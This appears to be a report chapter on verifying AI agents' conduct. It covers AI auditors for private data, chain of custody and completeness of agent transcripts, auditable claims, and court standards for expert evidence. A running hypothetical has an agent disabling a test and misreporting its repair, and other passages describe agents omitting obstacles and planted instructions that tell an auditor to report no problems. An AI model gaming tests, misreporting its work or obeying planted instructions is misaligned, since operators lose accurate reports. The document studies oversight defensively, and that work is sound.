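In the payment case, hardware attestation could establish that a particular model, with particular instructions, received the whole transcript and produced the report. Jeffrey Stephan's signature on a foreclosure affidavit did not even show that he had opened the file. But a notary attests to what she perceived, whereas the chip's signature only identifies the program that ran, its input and its output, so it is valid even if the transcript is false or the accusation is mistaken.

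### Inspectors that read secrets

Suppose the payment company now suspects that the same agent has been disabling tests for other customers. The operator refuses to hand over the transcripts because they contain those customers' code. A human auditor could read them under a secrecy agreement, but she would remember what she read. *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (Shumailov et al., 2025) argues that a capable AI model could act as the trusted third party instead, if it keeps no memory of the task and strict controls limit what information gets out.

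Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* describes how this might work. The two sides jointly hire an AI auditor and agree on its questions. The auditor reads all the data and asks for anything important that seems to be missing. It then reports its answers, how satisfied it is with its access, and whether it ran into attempts to mislead it. After both sides receive the report, the auditor deletes the data. Forethought thinks the most useful versions will be hard to build because they need to be very reliable. It suggests starting with narrower jobs, such as checking that the documents a litigant has withheld are legally privileged.

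Rowstron (2026), in *Agentic Witnessing*, built a prototype in which an AI auditor reads private files and may answer only true, false, unsure or error. Each answer carries at most two bits, so a session of 40 questions can leak no more than 80 bits, far too few to reveal a 256-bit secret key. The files' owner commits to a hash of every file at the start, and both the owner's system and the auditor sign a running hash of everything the auditor reads, so the owner cannot swap a file halfway through.

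Rowstron tested the prototype on the code behind 21 computer science papers, treating the code as secret. The first question was whether the code did what the paper described. The system's answer was yes for 18 papers, partly for two and no for one, and Rowstron judged the last three answers correct. When Rowstron supplied the wrong paper, the answer was no all 21 times. Three other questions were about the code alone, such as whether there was evidence that anyone had tested it. By Rowstron's count, 18 of the 63 answers to these questions changed when only the paper was swapped. Rowstron thinks these were mostly borderline cases. The test did not provide real secrecy, because Rowstron only simulated the secure hardware and used an outside Google model, which received material from the supposedly private files.

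The owner of the files could also plant instructions in them for the auditor to report no problems. Rowstron does not claim to prevent this, and relies on the signed record, which would include the planted instructions and could later serve as evidence. However, the owner keeps the full record, so the other side would need to suspect something and then get access to the record, perhaps through a court.

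*auditor in a box tools for third party auditing*, a post on the forum LessWrong, presents a working prototype on real secure hardware. Both sides sign a plan that fixes the instructions, the code and the permitted output, which can be as little as a single yes or no. If the inspector wrongly flags one side, that side can appeal by submitting further evidence inside the protected area. A public ledger records each appeal and its result, so repeated attempts to find wording that wins an appeal would be visible. One commenter pointed out that even a yes or no can leak a secret. A model secretly influenced by the auditor could raise a false alarm whenever it saw a laboratory using a certain new technique, and the auditor would learn about the technique before the laboratory won its appeal.

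### Inspection between rivals

These prototypes depend on a chip that both sides trust, which the United States and China may never have. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes a design that works without one. Devices on a data centre's network cables hash the traffic and send only the hashes to the inspecting country, while the inspected country keeps the data. Later the inspecting country picks some hashes at random, and the inspected country must feed the matching data into a sealed room inside its own facility.

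The room contains at least three separate computers, one trusted by each country and one by a third party. Each computer checks the data against the hashes and reruns the AI computation to confirm that it gives the recorded output. Inspector agents then look for forbidden uses. The system releases a verdict only if the computers agree. If they disagree, the two countries investigate. By default, the verdict contains little more than the hashes in question. Both countries have to trust some parts, but these are simple, such as glass fibre splitters, which they can examine under a microscope.

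Random sampling keeps the workload manageable. If a fraction p of the records breaks the rules, and every check of such a record detects the violation, then n random checks will find at least one with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If 1% of records break the rules, 300 checks give a 95% chance of catching one, however many records there are, and if only 0.1% do, the same chance takes about 3,000 checks.

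Cankaya draws on nuclear arms control. One system, CIVET, analyses radiation from a warhead and shows the inspectors only whether it passed. Cankaya also reports that researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and failed with anything beyond extremely simple chips, so this design has rival computers check each other.

The system has not been built, and Cankaya lists the inspector agents' resistance to manipulation as an open problem. Agreement between the three computers is good evidence that nobody tampered with one of them, but if they all run the same inspector model, they will also make the same mistakes.

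### Notaries' secrecy and court-appointed experts

People already trust notaries with their secrets. German notaries must keep confidential what they learn in office, and the criminal code punishes a breach with a fine or up to a year in prison. A notary remembers what she learns, so the law relies on her fear of punishment and of losing her post. An AI inspector that really does erase its data cannot sell or leak it afterward. But a notary who comes across something improper can refuse to act, while Rowstron's auditor has no way to report a problem that nobody asked about. Forethought's version leaves more room for such reporting, but its longer report could reveal more confidential information.

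Court-appointed experts are a closer match for AI inspectors. Courts in Düsseldorf developed a procedure for patent owners who suspect that a rival is secretly using their invention. The court sends an independent expert to inspect the rival's machines. The patent owner's lawyers may attend, but they may not tell even their own client what they learn. The rival can object that the expert's report contains trade secrets, and the court then decides how much the patent owner may see. As with an AI inspector, an outsider examines everything and the other side learns only the finding. Unlike with an AI inspector, a judge controls what is disclosed and the parties can question the expert. In American federal courts, Rule 706 of the Federal Rules of Evidence likewise requires a court-appointed expert to tell the parties what she found, and lets any of them cross-examine her.

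Rowstron's system gives the person asking only an answer to each question. The auditor's reasoning goes into a file that only the inspected party can open. A court would be unlikely to accept an expert who explained her conclusions only to the defendant. A fairer version could let a judge, or a third party both sides accept, read the reasoning when the two sides disagree.

An operator that lets an AI inspector read its transcripts has to trust that only the finding will get out. With secure hardware, that means trusting the chip maker, and trusting that nobody can infer the data from signs such as timing or power use. Duddu and He found that a model inside secure hardware can still reveal secrets in its answers, and they added special training and a filter to suppress this. In Cankaya's design, each country can rely on its own computer but also has to trust its inspections of the cables and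 the room.

The payment company on the other side also has to trust the chip maker and the inspector's judgement. An article in Lawfare argues that software has an advantage over human inspectors because both sides can examine every byte of the code. It cites a demonstration in which the nonprofit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic ran jointly inspected code on private data. The argument works well for the program around an AI model but less well for the model itself, since nobody can read its billions of weights and predict how it will judge a particular transcript. The payment company would have to rely on tests of how often the model is wrong.

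It would also have to trust that the operator gave the inspector all the relevant transcripts. The LessWrong post concedes that a box can prove that an agreed check ran, but not that the company did nothing outside the scope of that check. It proposes that human auditors with wide access to the company return periodically to look for activity the box missed.

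## Chain of custody and complete records

An AI monitor can read a transcript perfectly and still reach the wrong conclusion if someone altered the transcript or left part of it out. Courts face the same problem with physical evidence such as knives, blood samples and bags of powder, which pass through many hands before a jury sees them. Lawyers therefore authenticate each item by showing that it is what the party offering it says it is. For some items they also need a chain of custody, which is a record of everyone who held the item, in order, and what each person did to it.

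### A low threshold

In US federal courts, Rule 901 lets a party authenticate an item by producing evidence "sufficient to support a finding" that it is what the party claims. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts changes to the rules, explains that under Supreme Court precedent this standard requires only that a jury could reasonably find the claim more likely true than not. A judge who has doubts about an item can still admit it and let the jury decide whether it is genuine.

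State courts often apply the same standard. *Claiming deepfake was not enough to get video evidence suppressed* (Brown, 2026) describes an Iowa case in which a woman received a video of someone sexually abusing her while she slept. She recognised her bedroom, her clothes and the tattoo on the defendant's hand. The police never found the device that made the video and could not establish the file's history. The Iowa Supreme Court still upheld the conviction because her testimony was enough to authenticate the video. The defendant's lawyer had argued that AI can fabricate convincing videos, but had no evidence that this one was fake.

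A low threshold makes sense if judges and juries can recognise a fake once both sides have argued about it. According to an article presented in Legal Theory Blog's *Wang, Cerrone & Sevier on the Authentication Illusion* (2026), this ability is an unstated premise of the rules. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Meeting Agenda* (2026) outlines a possible remedy, draft Rule 901(c). A party who calls an item a deepfake would first have to produce enough evidence to support that finding. The other party would then have to show that the item is more likely than not authentic.

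*Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a working draft from September that would apply to documents as well as recordings. A challenger could use gaps in the chain of custody to satisfy the first step. Testimony like the Iowa woman's would not ordinarily satisfy the second step, because a good fake can fool someone who was there. The Iowa defendant would probably have lost under this draft too, unless the missing history of the file had satisfied the first step.

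The committee has not approved the draft. It postponed the question in May 2026 and heard from a panel of experts in October. The need for a new rule is uncertain, since only 15 of 931 federal judges who answered a survey had seen anyone challenge a recording or photograph as a deepfake. Brinsa points out that the survey could not count fakes that nobody questioned. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project on AI evidence. Even if approved, the draft would not help with a genuine transcript that lacks a page, because it addresses fabricated items.

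### Items that look alike

Courts expect the prosecution to account for the movements of interchangeable items like drugs, from the officer who sealed the bag to the clerk who stored it and the chemist who tested it. They do so because nobody can recognise a particular gram of white powder, whereas a witness can often authenticate a knife by pointing to a serial number or a chip in the handle. The prosecution must usually show a reasonable probability that nobody changed the item in any important respect.

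The prosecution can pass this test even if a link in the chain is missing. In *United States v. Howard-Arias* (1982), the Fourth Circuit allowed marijuana into evidence although one of the people who had handled it did not testify. The US Supreme Court noted in *Melendez-Diaz v. Massachusetts* (2009) that gaps in the chain normally affect how much weight the evidence deserves, not whether the jury may see it. A missing signature more often means that a clerk was careless than that someone swapped the bag, and jurors can judge which is more likely in a given case. If every gap kept evidence out, a trivial paperwork error could end a sound prosecution.

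A transcript, like a powder, can't be identified by sight, because an altered copy looks exactly like the original. A hash, or digital fingerprint, in effect gives it a serial number. Rule 902(14) covers certified copies of digital data, and the certificate can rest on matching hashes. Rule 902(13) covers certified records from an electronic process. Under both rules, the party offering the record must give the other side notice and a chance to inspect the record and the certificate.

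Judges sometimes reject inadequate certificates. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, an essay in the Texas Law Review, mentions a Mississippi case in which the court ruled that data tracking a UPS truck's movements were not self-authenticating, because the certificates did not address the accuracy of the process that produced the data. In the payment software case, an operator could easily certify that the jury's copy of the transcript matches the file in its archive, but it would need evidence about its software to certify that the software had recorded the agent's actions accurately.

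### Annie Dookhan's drug samples

Annie Dookhan worked from 2003 to 2012 as a chemist at a state laboratory in Boston that tested suspected drugs for the police. She reported far more results than her colleagues. She later admitted that she had identified many samples by looking at them instead of testing them, and that she had sometimes contaminated a sample so that a further test would agree with her first answer. In June 2011 the laboratory discovered that she had taken 90 samples from the evidence room without signing for them. She then filled in the log book and forged a colleague's initials.

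Dookhan pleaded guilty to 27 charges in 2013 and was sentenced to three to five years in prison. In April 2017 the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court dismissed 21,587 drug cases she had worked on. Many of the samples probably were drugs, but nobody could tell anymore which of her results came from a test.

The laboratory's custody records showed who had the powder, but not whether that person did any work with it. A second chemist checked results on a machine, but used material that Dookhan had prepared, and when the results disagreed, the sample could go back to her. The laboratory lacked a check that she could not influence. A colleague could have taken fresh material from a random selection of sealed bags and tested it without knowing her answer. An evidence log that she could not edit would also have made the missing signatures harder to hide.

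### What custody of a transcript must cover

An AI agent consists of a model and a harness, the software that passes the model's commands to tools and sends back the results. The harness usually writes the transcript too. To work out later what the agent did and why, an investigator needs a secure record of several things besides its messages:

- The exact versions of the model and the harness. Developers update models without changing the product's name, and software sometimes asks for one model and gets another. Kainan and Hershman (2026), in *Agentic process evidence*, propose a log format with separate fields for the model requested and the model that answered. These fields are optional in the proposal, which comes from two employees of the software company JFrog, but an investigator could hardly do without them.
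- The instructions. These include the operator's standing instructions and any project files that the harness adds, as well as the user's request. A project file that tells agents to disable obsolete tests would change the meaning of the edit in the payment case.
- The tool definitions, which tell the model what each tool does and what it may be used for. An agent that misuses a badly described tool may have made an honest mistake.
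- The settings, such as how much randomness the software allows in the model's choices, how long the agent may run and which actions need approval.
- The raw outputs. The investigator needs the model's replies as it produced them, including any that the harness refused, and the full results from the tools.
- Every later edit or summary. Harnesses often replace the early part of a long session with a summary, and operators remove customers' personal data. The record should show who or what made each change, and the operator should keep the original under restricted access.

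A monitor's report needs the same documentation, since the monitor is also a model with instructions and settings. Otherwise, an engineer investigating why the monitor missed something a few days earlier may unknowingly be testing a different version.

### Why a rerun may give a different answer

A chemist who doubts a drug test can test more powder from the same bag. Giving an agent its original task again is a less reliable way to check a transcript, because the agent may well produce a different result even if the transcript is accurate.

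A language model calculates how probable each possible next token is, and the software then usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. An operator can set the software to always pick the most probable token, but the same input can still produce different outputs. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of the additions affects the total. If a computer kept only four digits, adding 0.4 to 1,000 twice would give 1,000, but adding the two 0.4s first and then adding 1,000 would give 1,001. Servers process many users' requests together, and the order of the additions can depend on how many requests they are handling. When two tokens are almost equally probable, a rounding difference can change which one the software picks, and that choice affects the rest of the text.

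Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab asked a model the same question about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times, always taking the most probable token, and got 80 different answers (*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, 2025). All 1,000 answers matched for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". The team then rewrote the software to add numbers in a fixed order, and all 1,000 answers were identical.

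An agent's run can also vary because websites and files change and other services give new replies, and the developer may have withdrawn the model. If the engineer reran the repair and the agent left the test alone, it could still have altered the test the first time. A hundred reruns would give her a useful estimate of how often the agent does this, but she would still need the records to learn what happened in the original session. Preserving the records is therefore more important here than it is with a bag of powder.

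### Intact but incomplete

A record has integrity if nobody has changed it since the system wrote it. It is complete if it contains everything it should. Hashes and signatures protect a record's integrity, which people easily mistake for completeness.

In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) added a hash chain, in which each entry includes a hash of the one before, to a coding harness called aider. They then made the harness write false records. In 14 runs it left out a reply from the model, and in 14 others it added a sentence the model had never produced. The hash chain verified in all 28 runs because the harness had added the false records to the chain as it wrote them. Dai and colleagues also used an AI model to check the source code of 16 agent frameworks, and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the software that ran the agent.

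Records can lose content without sabotage. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, accepts one command at a time. If the model sends three, the harness rejects the reply, prompts for a single command, and records neither the reply nor the rejection. For this or a similar reason, Dai and colleagues found commands missing from 19 of 28 SWE-agent records in one set of runs. Such gaps were less common overall. Of 365 unaltered records, 33 would have misled a reader, and nearly all of these came from SWE-agent.

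AI readers did poorly at spotting alterations. Dai and colleagues gave three models 115 records with one careful change in each, along with the originals. One model flagged 49% of the altered records and 5% of the originals. Another flagged 85% of the altered records, but also 42% of the originals. Human readers, deciding by majority in groups of three, flagged 37% of the altered records and 10% of the originals. The three models, however, correctly named the software fault the agent had been working on in 74% to 91% of runs. A monitor can evidently understand a transcript well but be poor at judging whether it is complete.

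Comparing the harness's record with a second one did work. Dai and colleagues had the sandbox around the harness keep its own ledger of everything that passed between the harness and the model. A program then compared the two, treating entries found only in the ledger as omissions and entries found only in the harness's record as fabrications. On runs with a model that had played no part in designing the method, the comparison caught 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 clean records. Just giving the ledger to the AI readers did not help them name the fault more often.

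The same operator may control both the harness and the sandbox. The second record would then expose faulty software more reliably than it would expose a dishonest company. A copy held by the model's supplier would be better protected. In the experiment, the supplier's stored copy of every call matched the ledger byte for byte.

Crashes can also leave a record incomplete. *No Decision Without a Record* (Shaw, 2026) gives the example of an agent that asks to refund $450. The system that controls its permissions approves the refund, the agent sends the money, and the database crashes before saving the decision. When the database restarts, the hash chain is missing that entry but still verifies. In Shaw's test of a system whose setup allowed such losses, five crashes erased seven decisions, and every chain verified afterwards.

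Shaw's preferred design saves each decision before announcing it. In 70 test runs with 13 kinds of deliberate failure, none of the 155,946 requests led to an announced decision that was missing from the record. Saving first slows the system, and one customer's agents could get only about 58 decisions a second on a laptop before delays became long. Beshane (2026), in *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System*, measured a similar slowdown in another prototype, which handled about 27,000 requests a second without waiting for the disk and about 240 when it waited. Shaw's design also saved 4,548 decisions that reached the agent's software too late, so an auditor who finds a permission in the log can't assume that the action took place.

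An auditor can estimate how complete a record is if she knows how many events to expect. Brömme (2026), in *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes*, defines coverage as C = M/N, where N is the number of events that should have left a record and M is the number that did. If a hosting service's bill lists 40 uploads by the agent and the transcript has 38 of them, coverage is 95%. If the auditor had taken N from the transcript itself, she would have calculated 100%. Brömme warns that N has to come from an independent source, and that even full coverage doesn't show whether unexpected events were recorded.

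### Legal tools against omission

Lawyers have long dealt with records that are accurate but incomplete. One safeguard is the notary's numbered register, where a missing number shows that the record of an act is missing. Beshane's prototype similarly will not open a log with a gap in its numbering. This detects removed entries, but not events that were never numbered.

Rule 106 of the Federal Rules of Evidence guards against selective quotation. If one party introduces part of a statement, the other may require the introduction of any other part that in fairness the jury should consider at the same time. If the operator showed a jury only the agent's message that the repair had succeeded, the payment company could insist on including the reasoning text in which the agent decided to disable the test. Since December 2023, the operator can no longer block that text with a hearsay objection.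 The rule only helps a party who knows or suspects that something was left out, so it works best alongside a right to obtain the whole transcript before trial.

Courts can also hold a missing record against the party that destroyed it. In *Armory v. Delamirie* (1722), a chimney sweep's boy found a jewel and took it to a goldsmith's shop, where an apprentice removed the stones and refused to give them back. The judge told the jury that unless the goldsmith produced the jewel, they should value it as if it had held the finest stones that would fit. Lawyers call this an adverse inference. It removes the advantage of hiding evidence, because the court assumes the worst about what is missing.

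US federal courts now use this remedy cautiously for electronic records in civil cases. Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure applies when a party loses a record it should have kept for a lawsuit, because it failed to take reasonable steps to preserve it, and the record cannot be replaced. The court may then do what is needed to repair the harm to the other side. It may tell the jury to assume the record was unfavourable only if the party meant to deprive its opponent of it. An operator would therefore risk this inference if it deleted transcripts after a complaint, but usually not if it lost a week of them in a botched software update.

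A customer could ask for stricter terms in a contract. For example, the operator could agree to pay for the damage if it can't produce the transcript of a disputed session, whatever the reason the transcript is missing. This would give operators a reason to prevent accidental losses of records as well. But it would be harsh on a careful operator that suffered an unforeseeable failure, so it suits high-stakes work better than routine jobs.

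### Auditable claims

Even good records are of little use if nobody has said what they should prove. Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, borrow a principle from professional auditors, who check before accepting a job that there are suitable criteria and obtainable evidence. They call a claim about an agent auditable when it specifies four things:

1. the policy that the agent should follow, and which version of it;
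2. the actions and the period that the claim covers;
3. the records needed to check it, which must be obtainable, and who writes them;
4. the rule for reaching a verdict.

"Our agent is safe" fails before anyone opens a log.

Zhao and colleagues allow three verdicts on a claim that every action complied with a policy. The claim is *contradicted* if reliable records show a single violation. It is *supported* if the auditor has evidence that the records captured every relevant action and each action complied. In all other cases it is *undecidable*, and the auditor should name the missing record.

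Their worked example is an invented law or business office, where an agent reads documents and emails them. The firm says that a person approves every external email. To make this auditable, Zhao and colleagues narrow it to emails with attachments that the agent sent outside the firm in March 2026. Under version 3 of the firm's policy P-7, a signed-in person must first approve a grant, a permission that names the recipient and the hash of the attachment. The agent writes one log, the server that issues grants writes another, and the mail gateway, which every external email has to pass, writes a third. The auditor then meets five states of the evidence:

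- State A: She has only the agent's configuration, which includes an approval step and lets the agent write to any address. The claim is undecidable, because a configuration shows what the agent could do and contains no emails.
- State B: For one email, all three logs agree on the recipient and the attachment, and the server's log contains an approval from before the email went out. This email complied. The auditor would have to match every other email in March before she could support the claim.
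- State C: The gateway delivered an email to a press address. The agent's log contains a confirmation that someone gave in the chat window, but the server's log, which is complete for the period, contains no grant. The March claim is contradicted. The auditor still doesn't know what the person meant to approve.
- State D: The agent's log names no grant for another email, and the firm lost the server's log for that hour when it moved its data. The verdict on this email is undecidable, since the grant may have been in the lost log. The auditor reports the loss as a separate failing.
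- State E: The agent's log is signed, its hash chain verifies, and it lists three emails. The gateway's log has four from the same account. The agent may have sent the fourth by another route, its log may have dropped the entry, or a person may have used the account. The verdict on the fourth email is undecidable until another record shows who sent it.

Zhao and colleagues derive three conditions for supporting such claims about agents. There must be evidence that would reveal any action missing from the agent's own log (coverage), and an independent record that a person approved the particular action, including details such as the recipient (authorisation). The auditor must also check completeness separately from integrity.

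The proof of these conditions compares two versions of March. In one, the agent sent only approved emails, and in the other, it also sent an unapproved one and left it out of its log. An auditor who reads only the agent's log sees the same entries in both versions. A verdict of "supported" would be wrong in the second version and "contradicted" would be wrong in the first, so the only safe verdict is "undecidable". A signature doesn't help, because the agent would have signed the same entries either way.

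Accusations are easier to establish than clean reports. The engineer in the payment case needs only one reliable record to confirm that the agent changed a test file. To confirm a monitor's report that the agent altered no tests all month, she needs a record of every change to the test files, from a source that neither the agent nor its operator controls. A version control system on the payment company's own server would work well if all code had to be delivered through it.

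The proof assumes that independent records are accurate and that the audited party may omit actions from its log but never invents them. The aider experiment shows that harness software can both omit and invent actions. Zhao and colleagues have not tried the method on real audits, and in their example the firm's own IT department supplies the gateway's log. A customer who distrusts the whole firm, not just the team running the agent, would want a record from outside the firm.

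### Obstacles that agents leave out

An agent's closing message can also mislead when everything in it is true. Suppose the payment company's agent truthfully reports that it repaired the software and that 40 tests pass, but omits that it could not run a 41st test because a data file was missing. The company may then release broken software. Zhang's AI judge, described earlier, looked for false or overconfident claims of success, and a judge with those instructions could easily let this message through.

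A monitor with the full transcript could compare the failed commands with the closing message, but it would miss any that the harness had not recorded, such as the commands that SWE-agent drops. The company would also have to define which obstacles an agent must report. Agents run many commands that fail harmlessly, and a message that listed them all would make the important failure hard to find. A workable rule might require the agent to report every requested step that it skipped, replaced or could not finish. An auditor could then check that report against the sandbox's log of commands.

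### Logging duties in the EU

Under Article 12 of the EU's AI Act, a high-risk system must be able to log events automatically for as long as it exists. The Act also requires the companies that supply or use these systems to keep any logs they control for at least six months.

These duties do not apply yet. According to Zhao and colleagues, an amendment of July 2026 set the start date at 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment and credit scoring. The date is 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. Whether an agent counts as high-risk depends on what it does, and one that repairs payment software may well not qualify.

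Zhao and colleagues point out that Article 12 also does not specify which records would settle a particular claim or who should write them. An operator could comply with a log written by its own harness, even if that log omits refused commands. They suggest that standards bodies ask each operator to name a second writer, such as a mail gateway, for every important kind of action, and to compare the two records routinely. The payment company may have no rights under the Act, so its practical option is to put the same requirement in its contract with the operator.

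## When courts admit expert evidence

Even a complete transcript needs someone to interpret it. In the payment software case, the monitor infers from a long series of commands that the agent disabled a test and misled the company. In court, an expert witness usually draws the inferences from material that jurors cannot read for themselves.

Ordinary witnesses must mostly keep to what they saw and heard. Rule 701 of the Federal Rules of Evidence lets them add an opinion only if it rests on their own perception and needs no specialised knowledge. A neighbour may say that a driver looked drunk, but not that metal fatigue made the brakes fail. Jurors gain little from hearing a neighbour's everyday inferences because they can draw such inferences themselves. An expert may give opinions because jurors lack her knowledge, and she may base them on test results or records that other people produced.

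Jurors who need an expert's help are poorly equipped to judge whether the expert is competent. American judges therefore decide first whether the jury may hear the expert's opinion, a task lawyers call gatekeeping.

### From general acceptance to Rule 702

In 1923 a federal appeals court in Washington heard the case of James Frye, who had been convicted of murder. His lawyers had wanted a psychologist, William Marston, to testify that Frye's blood pressure showed he was telling the truth when he denied the killing. The court ruled against Frye because the test had not yet gained "general acceptance" among physiologists and psychologists.

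New York and some other states still use the *Frye* test, which spares judges from assessing the science themselves. But the test excludes a sound new method until there is a consensus, and it can admit an unsound one if everyone in the field practises it.

The Supreme Court dropped the test for federal courts in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993). Two families blamed the morning-sickness drug Bendectin for their children's birth defects. The company's expert had reviewed more than 30 published studies and found none showing that the drug caused malformations in humans. The families' eight experts relied on animal studies, chemical comparisons and an unpublished reanalysis of the human data. The lower courts had excluded these experts for lack of general acceptance. The Supreme Court sent the case back and told judges to examine whether an expert's reasoning is scientifically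 valid. It suggested five considerations:

- whether anyone can test the method, and has done so;
- whether other scientists have reviewed it and a journal has published it;
- its known or potential error rate;
- whether there are standards for carrying it out;
- whether the field generally accepts it.

The appeals court then excluded the families' experts again.

*Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999) arose from a crash that killed a passenger after a minivan's tyre burst. Dennis Carlson, a tyre expert, examined the tyre by sight and touch and blamed a defect. He looked for four physical signs that a driver had run a tyre underinflated or overloaded, and if he found fewer than two, he concluded that the tyre was defective. This tyre was bald in places, had two badly repaired punctures, and showed traces of the signs, which Carlson dismissed as too slight to count.

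The Supreme Court held that gatekeeping covers technical and experience-based testimony as well as science, and that judges may choose which *Daubert* considerations fit the case. It also held that, even if inspecting tyres by sight and touch is reasonable in general, the trial judge was entitled to reject it as a way of finding out why this particular tyre had failed.

Rule 702 now contains the main requirements. The expert's knowledge must help the jury, and her testimony must rest on sufficient facts or data. She must have used reliable principles and methods, and her opinion must reflect a reliable application of them to the case. Since December 2023 the rule has also stated that the party calling her must show the court that she more likely than not meets all four requirements. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules explains that many courts had been leaving these requirements to the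 jury, as questions of how much weight the testimony deserved.

Expert evidence must meet a higher standard than authentication requires. A judge can let the jury see a transcript despite having doubts about it, but can admit an expert's reading of it only if persuaded that the expert's method is reliable and was applied properly. The judge doesn't have to agree with the expert's conclusion, and may admit two experts who contradict each other.

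### Screening in England

Judges in England and Wales traditionally asked whether jurors needed help and whether the witness had expertise, and paid less attention to whether the method worked. Mark Dallagher went to prison for murder in 1998 after experts matched him to an ear print on the victim's window. In 2002 the Court of Appeal accepted that such evidence was admissible in principle, but quashed his conviction because new evidence cast doubt on the comparison's reliability. Testing later showed that DNA from the print was someone else's.

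In 2011 the Law Commission, which advises the government on legal reform, proposed a statutory reliability test for expert evidence in criminal trials. The government declined to legislate, but from 2014 the judiciary adopted much of the proposal in its practice directions. Under these directions, judges should consider the quality of the expert's data, the validity of her methods, whether she allowed for uncertainty in her results, and whether she followed established practice in her field.

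England also regulates forensic laboratories through a statutory code that took effect in October 2023. The code sets quality standards, and a court can take a breach into account. Some of the checking therefore happens in the laboratory, where inspectors can watch routine work. This approach suits AI monitors well because they produce far more reports than anyone could hold hearings about, so an operator or customer would have to check most of the process in advance.

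### How well judges have screened

Many judges have lacked the training to assess expert evidence. Gatowski and colleagues surveyed 400 American state judges in 2001 and found that only 4% clearly understood the concept of an error rate.

Courts have also screened expert evidence unevenly. In a 2000 review of decisions under *Daubert*, the law professor Risinger found that companies defending civil suits usually won their challenges to plaintiffs' experts, while criminal defendants nearly always lost their challenges to prosecution experts.

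Two scientific reviews suggest that judges had admitted a lot of weak forensic evidence. In one of them, *Strengthening Forensic Science in the United States* (2009), the National Research Council concluded that only DNA analysis had been rigorously shown to link a trace to a particular person or object consistently and with high certainty. The council also considered the courts ineffective at dealing with the problem.

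The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) followed with *Forensic Science in Criminal Courts* in 2016. It separated two questions that correspond to the last two requirements of Rule 702. A method has "foundational validity" if studies show that it can work, with a known level of accuracy. It has "validity as applied" if the examiner could use it reliably and did so in the case.

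PCAST argued that if a method depends on human judgement, only "black-box" studies can establish the first kind of validity. In these studies, researchers give many examiners samples whose true source the researchers know, then count the errors, without needing to know how the examiners reach their answers. Fingerprint comparison met this standard, although with more errors than many jurors would expect. Matching bullets to guns fell short because PCAST found only one suitable study, and bite-mark comparison fell far short. In one exercise, certified bite-mark examiners looked at photographs of 100 injuries and agreed unanimously in only four cases on whether there was enough evidence to judge if the injury was a human bite.

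The Justice Department declined to adopt PCAST's recommendations. Gatekeeping has probably kept some bad science out of civil trials, but this history gives little reason to assume a forensic method works just because judges have admitted it for decades. People who buy an AI monitor because other companies use it would be relying on something close to the *Frye* test.

### The FBI fingerprint study

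The best-known black-box study is *Accuracy and reliability of forensic latent fingerprint decisions* (2011), by Ulery and colleagues at the FBI and the research company Noblis. They gave 169 fingerprint examiners about 100 pairs of prints each, from a pool of 744 pairs. Each pair had a latent print (the kind a finger leaves on an object) and a clean print taken from a known person. Both prints came from the same finger in 520 pairs. For the other 224, the researchers searched an FBI database of more than 58 million people for prints that looked alike, to make the comparisons difficult.

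An examiner first saw the latent print alone and decided whether it was clear enough to use. She then compared it with the known print and chose between identification, exclusion and inconclusive. The study's main error rates come from the 10,052 comparisons in which the examiner had considered the latent print good enough for an identification:

| Examiner's answer | Same finger | Different fingers |
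|---|---|---|
| Identification | 3,663 | 6 |
| Exclusion | 450 | 3,622 |
| Inconclusive | 1,856 | 455 |
| Total | 5,969 | 4,083 |

Five examiners made the six wrong identifications, or false positives, which were 0.15% of the comparisons between prints from different fingers. The 450 wrong exclusions, or false negatives, were 7.5% of the comparisons between prints from the same finger, and 85% of the examiners made at least one. Examiners were evidently much more careful to avoid accusing an innocent person than missing a guilty one. Their profession had trained them that way, and a wrong identification can end an examiner's career.

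A follow-up published in 2012 had 72 of the examiners judge some of the same pairs again about seven months later. They repeated roughly nine in ten of their identifications and exclusions, so people, like language models, can give different answers to the same question.

Six errors are too few to estimate the false-positive rate precisely. Excluding inconclusive answers, PCAST counted 6 errors in 3,628 comparisons, or 1 in 604, and calculated that the true rate could plausibly be as high as 1 in 306. The examiners were also volunteers who knew they were taking a test. Crime laboratories can avoid alerting examiners to a test by mixing mock evidence into their ordinary work, as the Houston Forensic Science Center does.

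Hicklin and colleagues published a study of the same design in 2025. They collected 14,224 responses from 156 examiners on 300 pairs, using lookalikes from the FBI's newer and larger database. Examiners wrongly identified 0.2% of the pairs from different fingers and wrongly excluded 4.2% of the pairs from the same finger. These percentages include prints that the examiners set aside as unusable, so they are not directly comparable with the 2011 figures, but the results are broadly similar.

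However, one examiner made most of the false positives in the newer study, so an average over 156 people is weak evidence about any particular examiner. An average error rate for AI monitors would likewise be of little use to an engineer who needs to know how reliable a particular monitor is. The stakes are higher with monitors, because an operator may use a single model to read every transcript it has, while a careless examiner affects only her own cases.

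### When the answer is "inconclusive"

Researchers disagree about how to count inconclusive answers, and the choice can greatly change the error rate. In an FBI-sponsored study, 173 volunteer firearms examiners compared bullets and cartridge cases. Of 2,842 comparisons between bullets from different guns, examiners wrongly matched 20, correctly ruled out 961 and called 1,861 inconclusive. The 20 errors are 0.7% of all these comparisons, but 2% of those in which the examiner gave a definite answer. If every inconclusive answer counted as a mistake, the error rate would be 66%.

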